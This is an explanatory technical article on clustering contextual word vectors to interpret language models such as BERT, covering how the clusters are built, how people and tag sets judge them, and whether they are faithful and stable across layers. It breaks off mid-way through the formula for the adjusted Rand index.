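# Clustering contextual word vectors to explain language models: faithfulness and stability across layers

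## What the clusters are and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Clustering contextual word vectors is a way of studying the inside of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. The model turns every word it processes into a list of numbers, and it computes a new list for the word at each stage. A researcher can collect these lists for many thousands of words, use an algorithm to group similar ones, and print the words in each group. One group may contain the names of German towns, another superlative adjectives. Since 2022, researchers have used such groups to describe what a model has learned and to explain why it gave a particular answer. The second use is much harder to justify, because a group of words can make sense to a reader and still have no effect on the model's answer.

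### From a word to a contextual vector

A vector here is a list of numbers of fixed length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Two vectors are similar when the distance between them is small. The model looks up a vector for each word, then passes it through a stack of layers. BERT, the 2018 Google model that early clustering work concentrated on, has 12 layers in its basic version. In each layer, attention brings in information from other words in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each word's vector separately.

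A contextual vector is the list of numbers that a model holds for one word in one sentence at one layer. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, illustrate the effect of context with the word "trump", which can be a verb or part of the name of a family or a tower. In two invented sentences, "Clubs trump hearts tonight" and "Donald Trump spoke tonight", a model that ignores capital letters starts from the same vector for "trump", because the word and its position are the same. After the first layer the two vectors differ, because attention has added information about a card suit to one and about a first name to the other.

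In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much context changes a word's vector in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Vectors of the same word in different sentences resembled each other more than vectors of two different words did, but the resemblance was much weaker in the upper layers. In every layer, a single fixed vector per word accounted on average for less than 5% of the variation among that word's contextual vectors. A clustering algorithm can therefore put different occurrences of one word in different groups, which a list of dictionary words cannot do.

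The layers of these models (transformers, to give the design its name) have a further property that matters a good deal later on. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

next vector = current vector + the layer's update

In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with the update split into the attention part (MHA) and the feed-forward part (FFN), layer $\ell$ computes

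$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the word's vector on entry and $h_{\ell}$ its vector on exit. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that layers add to their input. The table follows "trump" through two layers, with vectors of only three numbers, all of them invented.

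| | "Clubs trump hearts tonight" | "Donald Trump spoke tonight" | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 0 |
| Layer 1 adds | (0.1, 0.7, 0.0) | (0.1, −0.2, 0.9) | |
| After layer 1 | (1.1, 1.2, 0.0) | (1.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 1.27 |
| Layer 2 adds | (0.0, 0.3, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.4) | |
| After layer 2 | (1.1, 1.5, −0.1) | (1.2, 0.2, 1.3) | 1.91 |

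The second and third numbers separate the verb from the name. The first number hardly changes because it is carried over from the starting vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and point out that information, once added, stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information.

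In recent models, the share of each vector carried over from earlier layers seems to grow with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The main measurement used ten school mathematics problems, though the paper repeats it on other Llama and Qwen models.

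In BERT, the next vector is a rescaled version of the sum. Transformers contain an operation called layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard spread. GPT-2 applies it to the input of each step, before the addition, while BERT and its relative RoBERTa apply it after the addition, as *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) sets out. BERT's order is the original one, according to *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). Old content still carries over in BERT, but its numbers change at every layer, so a distance measured in one layer is not directly comparable with a distance in the next.

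### Why researchers turned to clustering

Probing is the older way to find out what a contextual vector contains. A researcher picks a set of categories, such as noun and verb, and trains a small classifier to predict the category from the vector. If the classifier succeeds, the vector presumably holds that information. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) objected that a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for, and that the choice of categories brings in human bias. They also noted the known worry that a powerful enough classifier may learn the category itself instead of reading it from the vector.

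For example, standard part-of-speech tags group all numbers into one class, but Dalvi and colleagues found two adjacent clusters of decimals in BERT's vectors, one used for percentages and the other for sums of money. A probe for "number" would have scored well on these words but would not have revealed the distinction.

Dalvi and colleagues dropped the categories and clustered the vectors directly, labelling the groups only afterwards. Earlier work had shown that related words lie near one another in vector space, and in 2020 Julian Michael and colleagues had used a classification task to find hidden categories. Dalvi and colleagues wanted groups that did not depend on any task. In 2024 Yu and colleagues extended the approach from describing a model to explaining single predictions, with a method called LACOAT. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg,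 Yu and colleagues, 2025) moved to pairs of layers. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for clustering, which had limited the method to small datasets. Both of these later papers use vector quantisation, which learns a fixed set of prototype vectors and assigns each contextual vector to one of them.

Hassan Sajjad is an author of all four papers, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers testing their own methods. The models whose vectors the papers cluster are also small by current standards. The largest, Llama-2-7B, has seven billion parameters.

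### Three claims that need separate evidence

Readers who see a tidy list of words can easily accept three claims at once: the vectors form groups, people find the groups meaningful, and the model uses the groups when it predicts.

A clustering algorithm set to return 1,000 clusters will return 1,000 from any data, even random numbers, so its output alone doesn't show that the vectors form real groups. Evidence for real groups could include clear gaps between them, or the same groups appearing when someone repeats the clustering on other text.

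The evidence that the clusters are meaningful comes from human judgement. Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely, as a group of words held together by some linguistic relation, and treat each cluster as a candidate concept until a person can name the relation. Their annotators found 243 of 279 sampled clusters meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues note that, in the remaining clusters, BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot grasp. The model could therefore still use a cluster that nobody understands.

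Whether the model uses a cluster depends on its computation, so neither gaps nor human judgements can settle the question. Dalvi and colleagues found clusters that group people's names by demography, even where the sentence gave no hint of it, and they warn that a model judging loan applications should not rely on the background of a name. An auditor who finds such a cluster in a loan model has good reason to worry, but the finding does not establish that the model turns anyone down because of it. The information may be left over in the vector from earlier training on general text and have no effect on the decision.

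LACOAT depends on the same step. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that the cluster containing a word's vector represents the facet of the word that the model is using, and that the cluster is therefore a correct explanation. They test both hypotheses by removing the cluster's average vector from the model's internal state.

### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

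Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do better work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was random.

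Some of the evidence for LACOAT comes from human judgments. Four annotators looked at 50 predictions, and for 44 of these a majority said the cluster helped them understand the prediction. This is good evidence of plausibility but has no bearing on faithfulness, which Yu and colleagues sensibly test separately.

What would count as a test? Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and they ask for degrees: faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. They leave the measurement itself to others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, fill the gap with a simple principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An observer guesses the model's answers to slightly altered questions, first without the explanation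 and then with it, and the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the share of correct guesses and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. With invented numbers, an explanation that lifts the observer from 80% to 85% has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so its score is 0.25. Mayne and colleagues applied the test to explanations that 18 models wrote of their own answers, and found scores of 0.11 to 0.37.

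The same principle could be applied to a cluster instead of a written explanation, but a good score would not show that the model uses the cluster. Suppose a classifier nearly always gives a negative verdict to film reviews with words from a "tedious, dull, plodding" cluster. Knowing about the cluster helps an observer guess the verdict, whether the classifier responds to the cluster or to something else in the same reviews. Telling these apart requires intervening in the model and checking whether the output changes.

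### Stability and persistence

A cluster that keeps turning up inspires confidence, and it can keep turning up in two quite different ways.

Stability is the extent to which the same clusters return when a researcher repeats the clustering of one layer with other data, other settings or another random starting point (a "seed"). The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two divisions of the same items. An ARI of 1 means that the divisions are identical, and 0 means that they agree as much as expected by chance. Persistence is the extent to which the same word occurrences stay together from one layer to another, and a cluster whose members stay together is called inherited. A cluster in layer 8 can be highly stable even if its members are in different clusters by layer 9. A group can also persist through every layer in one run and not appear at all in the next run with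 a different seed.

Stability matters to faithfulness mainly because unstable explanations are likely to be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identify several assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One, which they call the Prediction Assumption, is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. They observe that this test is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a few bad cases are enough to disprove it and a proof would need a vast number of good ones. Suppose that "trump" is clustered with card terms under one random seed and with verbs of winning under another. The explanation has changed, although the input, the output and the model are the same. The problem is milder if one cluster merely contains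 the other, as "names" contains "politicians". But if "trump" were clustered with card terms every time, that would only establish that the vectors have this structure. The model might not use it, just as the loan model's demographic clusters might appear on every run without influencing any loan decision.

Persistence is even weaker evidence, because the architecture produces it by default. If a layer's update were zero for every word, every vector would pass through unchanged and every cluster would persist, even though the layer had done nothing. Real layers do more, but the first number in the "trump" table also passes through unchanged, so a cluster that depended on it would survive both layers whether or not either layer used it. Garg and colleagues similarly trace persistent features, which seem duplicated when layers are examined one at a time, to the additive residual stream. Csordás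 and colleagues found that most updates are small in the second half of a deep model, so inherited clusters should be especially common there.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A layer may use information and delete it in the same step, so a cluster that disappears between two layers could have been essential to the computation there.

The checks therefore have a natural order. The first step is to build the clusters, and the second is to vary the distance measure, the rule for merging groups and the number of clusters to see which groups survive. Reading the clusters at different layers then helps assess their plausibility, and following word occurrences upward through the model measures persistence. The tests of use come last. They check whether membership in a cluster predicts the model's output, whether removing the cluster changes that output, and, where a cluster is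 inherited from an earlier layer, whether the computation between the two layers uses it or the residual stream only carries it forward.

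## Building the clusters, step by step

Most later work takes its clustering procedure from the study of BERT by Dalvi and colleagues. The procedure groups word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters for each layer. Limited computer memory forced some of the design choices, and those choices affect what a cluster can contain.

### From news sentences to vectors

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million tokens (individual occurrences of words), from a large collection of 2018 news. They cut these to about 210,000 tokens by dropping words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than 10 times, and closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of").

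Taken literally, the last rule removes every common word, leaving only words that occur between two and ten times. The 210,000 tokens must therefore come from at least 21,000 different words. "Trump" almost certainly occurs more than ten times in 250,000 news sentences from 2018, so the rule would have removed it. The clusters therefore describe how BERT handles fairly rare words. Common words still influence their neighbours' vectors through attention, because BERT processes the complete sentences.

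Later papers describe the filter differently. In the LACOAT paper, Yu and colleagues dropped words that occur fewer than five times and sampled 20 occurrences of each remaining word, which they describe as in line with the original settings. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) describe a filter that drops words with fewer than five or more than 1,000 occurrences. They also tested such a filter on layer 20 of Llama-2-7B. It removed half of the data, and the share of part-of-speech categories for which they found a matching cluster fell from 56% to 29%.

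BERT's tokeniser splits many rarer words into pieces, and each piece has its own vector. Dalvi and colleagues average these vectors to get one vector per word. As a made-up example, if "housekeeping" splits into "house" with the vector (2, 0) and "keeping" with the vector (4, 2), the word's vector is (3, 1). Real BERT vectors have 768 numbers.

Each token now has 13 vectors, one from the embedding layer (the starting vector) and one from each of the 12 layers above it. Clustering each layer separately produces 13 partitions of the same 210,000 tokens, and nothing in the procedure links a cluster in layer 8 to any cluster in layer 9.

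### Merging under Ward's rule

The algorithm is agglomerative: every vector starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until K remain. It needs a rule for choosing the pair. Dalvi and colleagues use Ward's criterion, which keeps the spread inside the clusters as small as possible. The spread of a cluster A is the sum of the squared Euclidean distances from its members to its centroid $c_A$, the average of its vectors:

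$$W(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \lVert x - c_A \rVert^2$$

Merging A and B replaces two centroids with one, which usually lies farther from the members, so the total spread grows. The growth is the cost of the merge, and it depends only on the sizes of the two clusters and the distance between their centroids:

$$\text{cost}(A,B) = W(A \cup B) - W(A) - W(B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2$$

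At each step, the algorithm computes this value for every pair of clusters, merges the pair with the lowest value, and computes the new cluster's centroid. In an invented example, five tokens each have a vector of two numbers. Two are decimals from percentages, at (0, 0) and (0, 1), two are decimals from sums of money, at (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the fifth is "Berlin", at (9, 1).

| Step | Merge | Size factor | Squared distance between centroids | Cost | Clusters left |
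|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the two percentages | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | the two sums of money | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | percentages with money | 1 | 9.25 | 9.25 | 2 |
| 4 | all decimals with "Berlin" | 4/5 | 56.31 | 45.05 | 1 |

Stopping at K = 3 gives separate clusters for percentages and money, as in BERT's last layer, while K = 2 gives one cluster of decimals. The merges form a tree, and K determines where to cut it, so a single run contains both the fine and the coarse grouping.

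The size factor matters more in real data. Two clusters of 100 vectors each have a factor of 50, while a single vector joining a cluster of 100 has a factor of 0.99. At equal distances, the algorithm will therefore add a single vector to a cluster long before it merges two large clusters. Each merge adds the least spread possible at that step, but the algorithm never undoes a merge, so the final partition may not have the smallest total spread possible with 1,000 clusters.

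Dalvi and colleagues set K to 1,000 by trial, which puts 210 tokens in the average cluster. They wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. They also tried two standard methods for choosing K, but neither gave reliable results. The elbow method looks for the point beyond which extra clusters reduce the spread within clusters only a little, and the silhouette score compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. If the vectors fell into clearly separated groups, these methods would probably have found a preferred number, so their failure is a first hint that many of the boundaries are gradual.

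### How people and tag sets judged the clusters

Annotation by hand is expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues had people judge only 279 clusters, chosen at random from the 1,000 in the last layer. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, alongside the sentences the words came from. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which also let annotators look words up on Google.

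Annotators first judged whether the cluster was meaningful, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge". Those who answered yes then gave the cluster a label, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", by choosing an existing one or adding a new one. For the second question, annotators saw the cluster next to its sibling in the merge tree and judged whether the two together would also form a meaningful group.

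The 243 clusters that passed the first question make up 87.1% of the sample. For a random sample of this size, the figure for all 1,000 clusters should lie between roughly 83% and 91%. Of 187 sibling pairs, 142 (75.9%) formed a meaningful larger group, such as American and British rock bands. The annotators used 174 labels, of which 152 are semantic and only one is syntactic. Their instructions were to look for shared meaning first and syntax second, which may explain part of the imbalance.

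Agreement on the first question came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Raw agreement was 91.7%, but annotators who answered at random, saying yes to almost nine clusters in ten as the real annotators did, would still agree on nearly 79%. The observed agreement covers about 61% of the distance between that chance level and perfect agreement, which researchers conventionally call substantial. This figure probably somewhat overstates how well the annotators agreed, because it compares each annotator with the consolidated answers, which that annotator helped produce, rather than with the other annotators. The number of annotators is also unclear. Dalvi and colleagues mention three annotators, while Alam and colleagues mention six linguists. Possibly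 three of the six judged each cluster.

The study reports no comparison group, which is a larger gap in the evidence. People are good at finding what words in a list have in common, so the 87.1% shows only that they can name something in most of the clusters. If the annotators had also judged groups from a simpler source, such as words clustered by spelling or by a single fixed vector per word, comparing the results would show how much BERT's contextual vectors add.

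Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels to cover all 1,000 clusters. They tagged every token with existing linguistic categories and counted a cluster as aligned with a category when at least 90% of its tokens carried that tag. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters aligned with a part of speech and 23% with a pattern of capital letters, while every other set of categories matched fewer than 10%. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the part-of-speech figure rose to 50%.

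The gap between 30% and 87.1% arises because readers can see connections that the part-of-speech test misses. A cluster that mixes "Sweden" with "Swedish", for example, fails the test because one is a noun and the other an adjective. The test's part-of-speech tags also came from a classifier that Dalvi and colleagues had built on BERT, the same model that produced the clusters. BERT's confusions could therefore make the clusters and tags agree where a human tagger would not.

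Both the annotation and the automatic labels measure plausibility only, since neither involves BERT's output.

### The memory limit and the cheaper methods

Ward clustering compares every cluster with every other, and the standard implementation keeps the distances in memory. With 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 GB. Memory grows with the square of the number of vectors, so a million vectors would need about 10,000 GB, and all 5 million tokens in the sampled sentences would need about 250,000 GB. This memory requirement is the reason for the severe filter.

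Hawasly and colleagues tested two ways around the limit. One, the leaders algorithm, shrinks the data before clustering. It goes through the vectors once, in arbitrary order, and a vector within a set distance of an earlier one becomes its follower. It then replaces each leader and its followers with their average, and Ward clustering runs on the averages. The resulting clusters depend on the order of the vectors and the chosen distance, and they differ from those Ward clustering produces on the full data.

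K-means compares each vector with K centroids instead of with every other vector. It starts from K provisional centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, and recalculates each centroid as the average of its assigned vectors. It repeats these last two steps until the centroids stop moving. With K = 600, the value in this study, each vector needs 600 comparisons per round, however many other vectors there are. Poor starting centroids can lead to a poor result, so Hawasly and colleagues ran the algorithm from ten different starts.

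To compare the methods they needed a score. They fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging (that is, trained it further on that one task), on the reasoning that its upper layers would then organise words by those tags and a good algorithm should recover them. The score averages two proportions:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{aligned clusters}}{\text{all clusters}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{categories with at least one aligned cluster}}{\text{all categories}}$$

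They call the first proportion alignment and the second coverage. Coverage guards against an algorithm that finds only noun clusters, even if it finds 300 of them. The alignment threshold here is 95%, up from the original 90%, and a cluster must contain more than five different words to count. The table gives the results for part-of-speech tags in layer 12, with memory and processor time averaged over layers 10 to 12.

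| Method | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage | Memory | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-means did better than Ward on the same tokens and better still on the full data, with about 3% of the memory. It also beat Ward on two other sets of tags and in two other models, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The leaders method came close to K-means and slightly beat it on one set of grammatical tags in layers 10 and 11.

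These results are a good reason to use k-means for large data, but the score is coarse. With 48 part-of-speech tags and 600 clusters, most tags can spread over many clusters. A cluster of arbitrary singular nouns would count as perfectly aligned, just as a cluster of German towns would. A higher score therefore means that an algorithm mixes tags less often, but it is little evidence that the groups within a tag make sense.

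The score also depends on the counting method. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and applied Ward clustering with K = 600 to its last layer. They found that 87% of the clusters aligned, compared with 47.8% in the table, but they used the 90% threshold and a different word filter. Because two very similar set-ups gave such different scores, the scores are useful mainly for comparisons within one study.

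Yu and colleagues also doubted the methods that need less computation because they may miss groups with irregular boundaries. K-means assumes roughly spherical clusters, and the fixed distance in the leaders method has a similar effect. Their 2026 successor method, VQLC, replaces the clustering algorithm with a small three-part neural network. The network works on vectors from a language model that stays unchanged.

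The first part, the encoder, transforms each contextual vector $h$ into a new vector $z$ of the same length. The second part holds a codebook of 400 prototype vectors and replaces $z$ with the nearest prototype, $e$. The third part, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original vector from the prototype alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert z - e \rVert^2$$

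where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards prototypes that preserve as much of the original vector as possible. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the prototype assigned to it. Only the encoder and decoder learn from this formula. Each prototype instead moves gradually towards the average of the vectors that land on it, in running totals that keep 99% of their old value at each step. The updates resemble those of k-means, but they take place in a space that the encoder has learned.

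Prototypes can end up with no vectors assigned to them. Yu and colleagues therefore start with prototypes that are far apart, and they move any prototype that goes unused for 100 training steps to a vector that the current codebook represents badly. After training, all the tokens assigned to one prototype form a cluster. Each cluster is represented by the average of its members' encoder outputs, so this average is only indirectly based on the language model's own vectors.

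The time and memory figures come from a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters and vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 500,000 tokens, VQLC took about 9 minutes and used 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means took about 7 minutes and used 17.5 GB. Ward clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 GB at 200,000, and failed beyond that. The comparison with Ward isn't exact because VQLC and k-means ran on graphics processors, and their memory figures are for those chips.

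VQLC uses less memory than k-means but is no faster. Its memory use stays nearly flat because it processes the vectors in small batches. K-means also has a mini-batch version, but the growing memory use in the test suggests that Yu and colleagues used the ordinary one. VQLC is therefore preferable to k-means only if it produces better clusters.

For that, they asked three language models to rank the clusters that each method offered as explanations of 600 predictions. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Ward clustering in 3 and k-means in 1. The judges saw the input text, the prediction and the contents of the clusters, but not the model's computation, so this too is evidence of plausibility. The result also fits poorly with the earlier study, in which k-means beat Ward, so agreement with grammatical tags and relevance to a particular prediction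 are evidently different qualities.

### Why a classifier assigns new words

A finished partition covers only the tokens that went into it, so to explain a prediction on new text, a researcher has to assign the new vectors to clusters. To extend their labelled clusters to 2 million more sentences, Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning each new vector to the cluster with the nearest centroid, but found the assignments inaccurate. They attribute this to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes.

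Ward's merging can cause the problem even with six one-dimensional vectors, such as the invented values 0, 0, 13, 26, 40 and 40. The algorithm first merges the identical pairs, which adds nothing to the within-cluster sum of squares, then merges 13 with 26, which adds 84.5. The new pair's centroid, 19.5, is slightly nearer to 0 than to 40, so at K = 2 the clusters are {0, 0, 13, 26} and {40, 40}, with centroids 9.75 and 40. The vector 26 is 16.25 from its own centroid but only 14 from the other, so the nearest-centroid rule would put it in the wrong cluster, even though it was in the data used to form the clusters.

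Dalvi and colleagues switched to logistic regression, a classifier trained on the clustered vectors and their cluster numbers. For each cluster $k$ it learns a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it assigns a new vector $z$ to the cluster with the highest score, $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The nearest-centroid rule has the same form, with the weights fixed at $2c_k$ and the constant at $-\lVert c_k \rVert^2$. Because logistic regression learns its weights and constants, it can place the boundary in the example anywhere between 26 and 40, whereas the centroid rule places it halfway between the centroids, at 24.875.

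The improvement is limited because the boundary between any two clusters is still flat, so a cluster that curves around another will lose some of its members. Dalvi and colleagues measured a precision of 75% on held-out data and then accepted an assignment only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97. This produced a dataset of 997,195 labelled tokens, but it also discarded many assignments that may have been correct.

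K-means avoids this form of the difficulty because each cluster is defined as the vectors nearest to one centroid. VQLC assigns new vectors to the nearest prototype for the same reason. This convenience doesn't show that either method follows the shape of the data more closely.

### From clusters to an explanation of one prediction

LACOAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, combines these pieces in four modules. As an invented example, suppose a classifier judges the film review "A tedious film with fine costumes" to be negative.

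The first module, ConceptDiscoverer, runs in advance. It clusters the contextual vectors of the classifier's training data with Ward's rule, using 400 clusters for sentiment and 600 for part-of-speech tagging. For tasks that classify whole texts, it also includes the vector of [CLS], a special token that BERT-type classifiers use to represent the entire input. A cluster can then contain words, [CLS] vectors, or both.

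PredictionAttributor picks out the parts of the new input that matter most to the prediction. It uses integrated gradients, an established method that starts from a vector of zeros and moves in 500 small steps to the word's actual vector $z$. At each step it measures how strongly the model's score $F$ for the predicted label responds to a small change in each number:

$$\text{IG}_i = z_i \cdot \frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{500}\,z\right)$$

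Together these values give each word an attribution score. The module selects words from the highest score down until they account for at least half of the total score. If "tedious" had 45% of the total and "fine" had 20%, it would select those two.

ConceptMapper then uses logistic regression to assign the vectors of the selected words to clusters, though the classifier is less accurate in the upper layers. The vector for "tedious" might be assigned to a cluster with "dull" and "plodding". That cluster is the explanation, and a reader learns more from it than from the highlighted word alone. If "fine" were assigned to a cluster of words for financial penalties, the reader could see that the model had used the wrong sense of the word, which highlighting could not show.

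In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the most important vector is usually [CLS]. Its cluster contains other [CLS] vectors, each representing a whole training text, so the explanation can't be a list of words. Yu and colleagues instead show five random sentences from the cluster, though they concede that it is harder for the reader to work out what these have in common.

PlausiFyer, the last module, is meant to help with that. It gives ChatGPT the new sentence and the contents of the cluster and asks for a short description of what they share. ChatGPT has no access to the classifier's computation, so its description may be plausible without being faithful. Yu and colleagues also withheld the predicted label, because they had noticed that ChatGPT would relate the cluster to whatever label it received, right or wrong. The annotators judged the description accurate in 22 of 50 cases and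 helpful in 17, whereas the cluster alone had helped in 44.

PredictionAttributor is the only one of the four modules that measures what affects the model's output, and it does so for single words. It can show that the vector for "tedious" influenced the prediction. But that vector also holds information about spelling, grammar and position in the sentence, and the influence could come from any of it. The design assumes that when a vector influences the prediction, the information it shares with its cluster is responsible.

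## How distance, linkage and the number of clusters change the result

A LACOAT explanation consists of the cluster that contains an important word, so it depends on how the researcher chooses to measure the distance between two vectors, how they measure the distance between two groups of vectors, and when they stop merging groups. None of these choices follows from the language model itself. If one reasonable set of choices puts "trump" among card terms and another puts it among surnames, the explanation depends as much on the researcher's choices as on the model.

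### Four linkages and six points

Agglomerative clustering needs a linkage, the rule that says how far apart two clusters are. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, give the formulas for three common rules. For clusters $A$ and $B$ and a distance $d$ between single items,

$$\ell_{\text{single}} = \min_{x\in A,\,y\in B} d(x,y), \qquad \ell_{\text{complete}} = \max_{x\in A,\,y\in B} d(x,y), \qquad \ell_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{x\in A}\sum_{y\in B} d(x,y)$$

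Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their two closest members, complete linkage by their two farthest, and average linkage by the average over all pairs between them. Ward's rule, the one applied to BERT, uses how much merging the two clusters would increase the total spread within clusters.

This example uses single linkage to group six invented vectors of one number each (0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.1) into K = 2 clusters. The gaps between neighbours grow slowly, from 1 to 1.5. Single linkage first merges 0 and 1. The closest member of that cluster is 1.1 away from 2.1, so 2.1 joins next, then 3.3 at a distance of 1.2 and 4.6 at 1.3. The result is {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6} and {6.1}.

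The other three rules also merge 0 and 1 first, but under them {0, 1} is then farther from 2.1 than 3.3 is. The next merges therefore produce three pairs, {0, 1}, {2.1, 3.3} and {4.6, 6.1}, leaving one more merge.

| Possible last merge | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} with {2.1, 3.3} | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.84 |
| {2.1, 3.3} with {4.6, 6.1} | 4.0 | 2.65 | 7.02 |

All three rules lead to the first option and produce the clusters {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.6, 6.1}. If 4.6 were the word to be explained, single linkage would group it with 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, while the other rules would group it only with 6.1.

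Single linkage adds one neighbour after another to a cluster, an effect known as chaining. Carlsson and Mémoli show that it produces the same tree for points spaced one unit apart along a line, however long, as for points that all lie one unit from each other. Practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage for this reason. Dalvi and colleagues mention single and average linkage as possible ways to avoid Ward's memory requirement, but warn that each makes its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data. With single linkage, a few stray vectors between two groups of words are enough to join them, and a sample of 210,000 tokens probably contains many such vectors.

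The six points have no natural division, so no linkage gives the right answer. K-means can produce a different division, {0, 1, 2.1} and {3.3, 4.6, 6.1}, with a total spread of 6.13, compared with 7.19 for Ward's result. Ward's rule cannot reach this lower-spread division because it merged 2.1 with 3.3 early.

The choice of algorithm also changes the clusters found in real vectors. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaled-up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, an earlier version of their comparison of clustering methods, plotted the cluster sizes that Ward clustering and k-means produced from identical BERT vectors. Ward clustering gave more small clusters and a longer tail of sizes, which they suspect reflects its sensitivity to outliers, while k-means gave more medium-sized clusters. K-means led by about 12 percentage points in alignment with both part-of-speech and semantic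 tags, but by only about 3 points for one detailed grammatical scheme. Two methods can also have equal alignment scores and still group individual tokens quite differently.

### How far two partitions agree

The adjusted Rand index compares the groupings token by token. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether both partitions put the pair together. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of items that lie in cluster $i$ of the first partition and cluster $j$ of the second, $a_i$ and $b_j$ the sizes of those clusters, and $n$ the number of items. The number of pairs in a group of $m$ items is $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$, and

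$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

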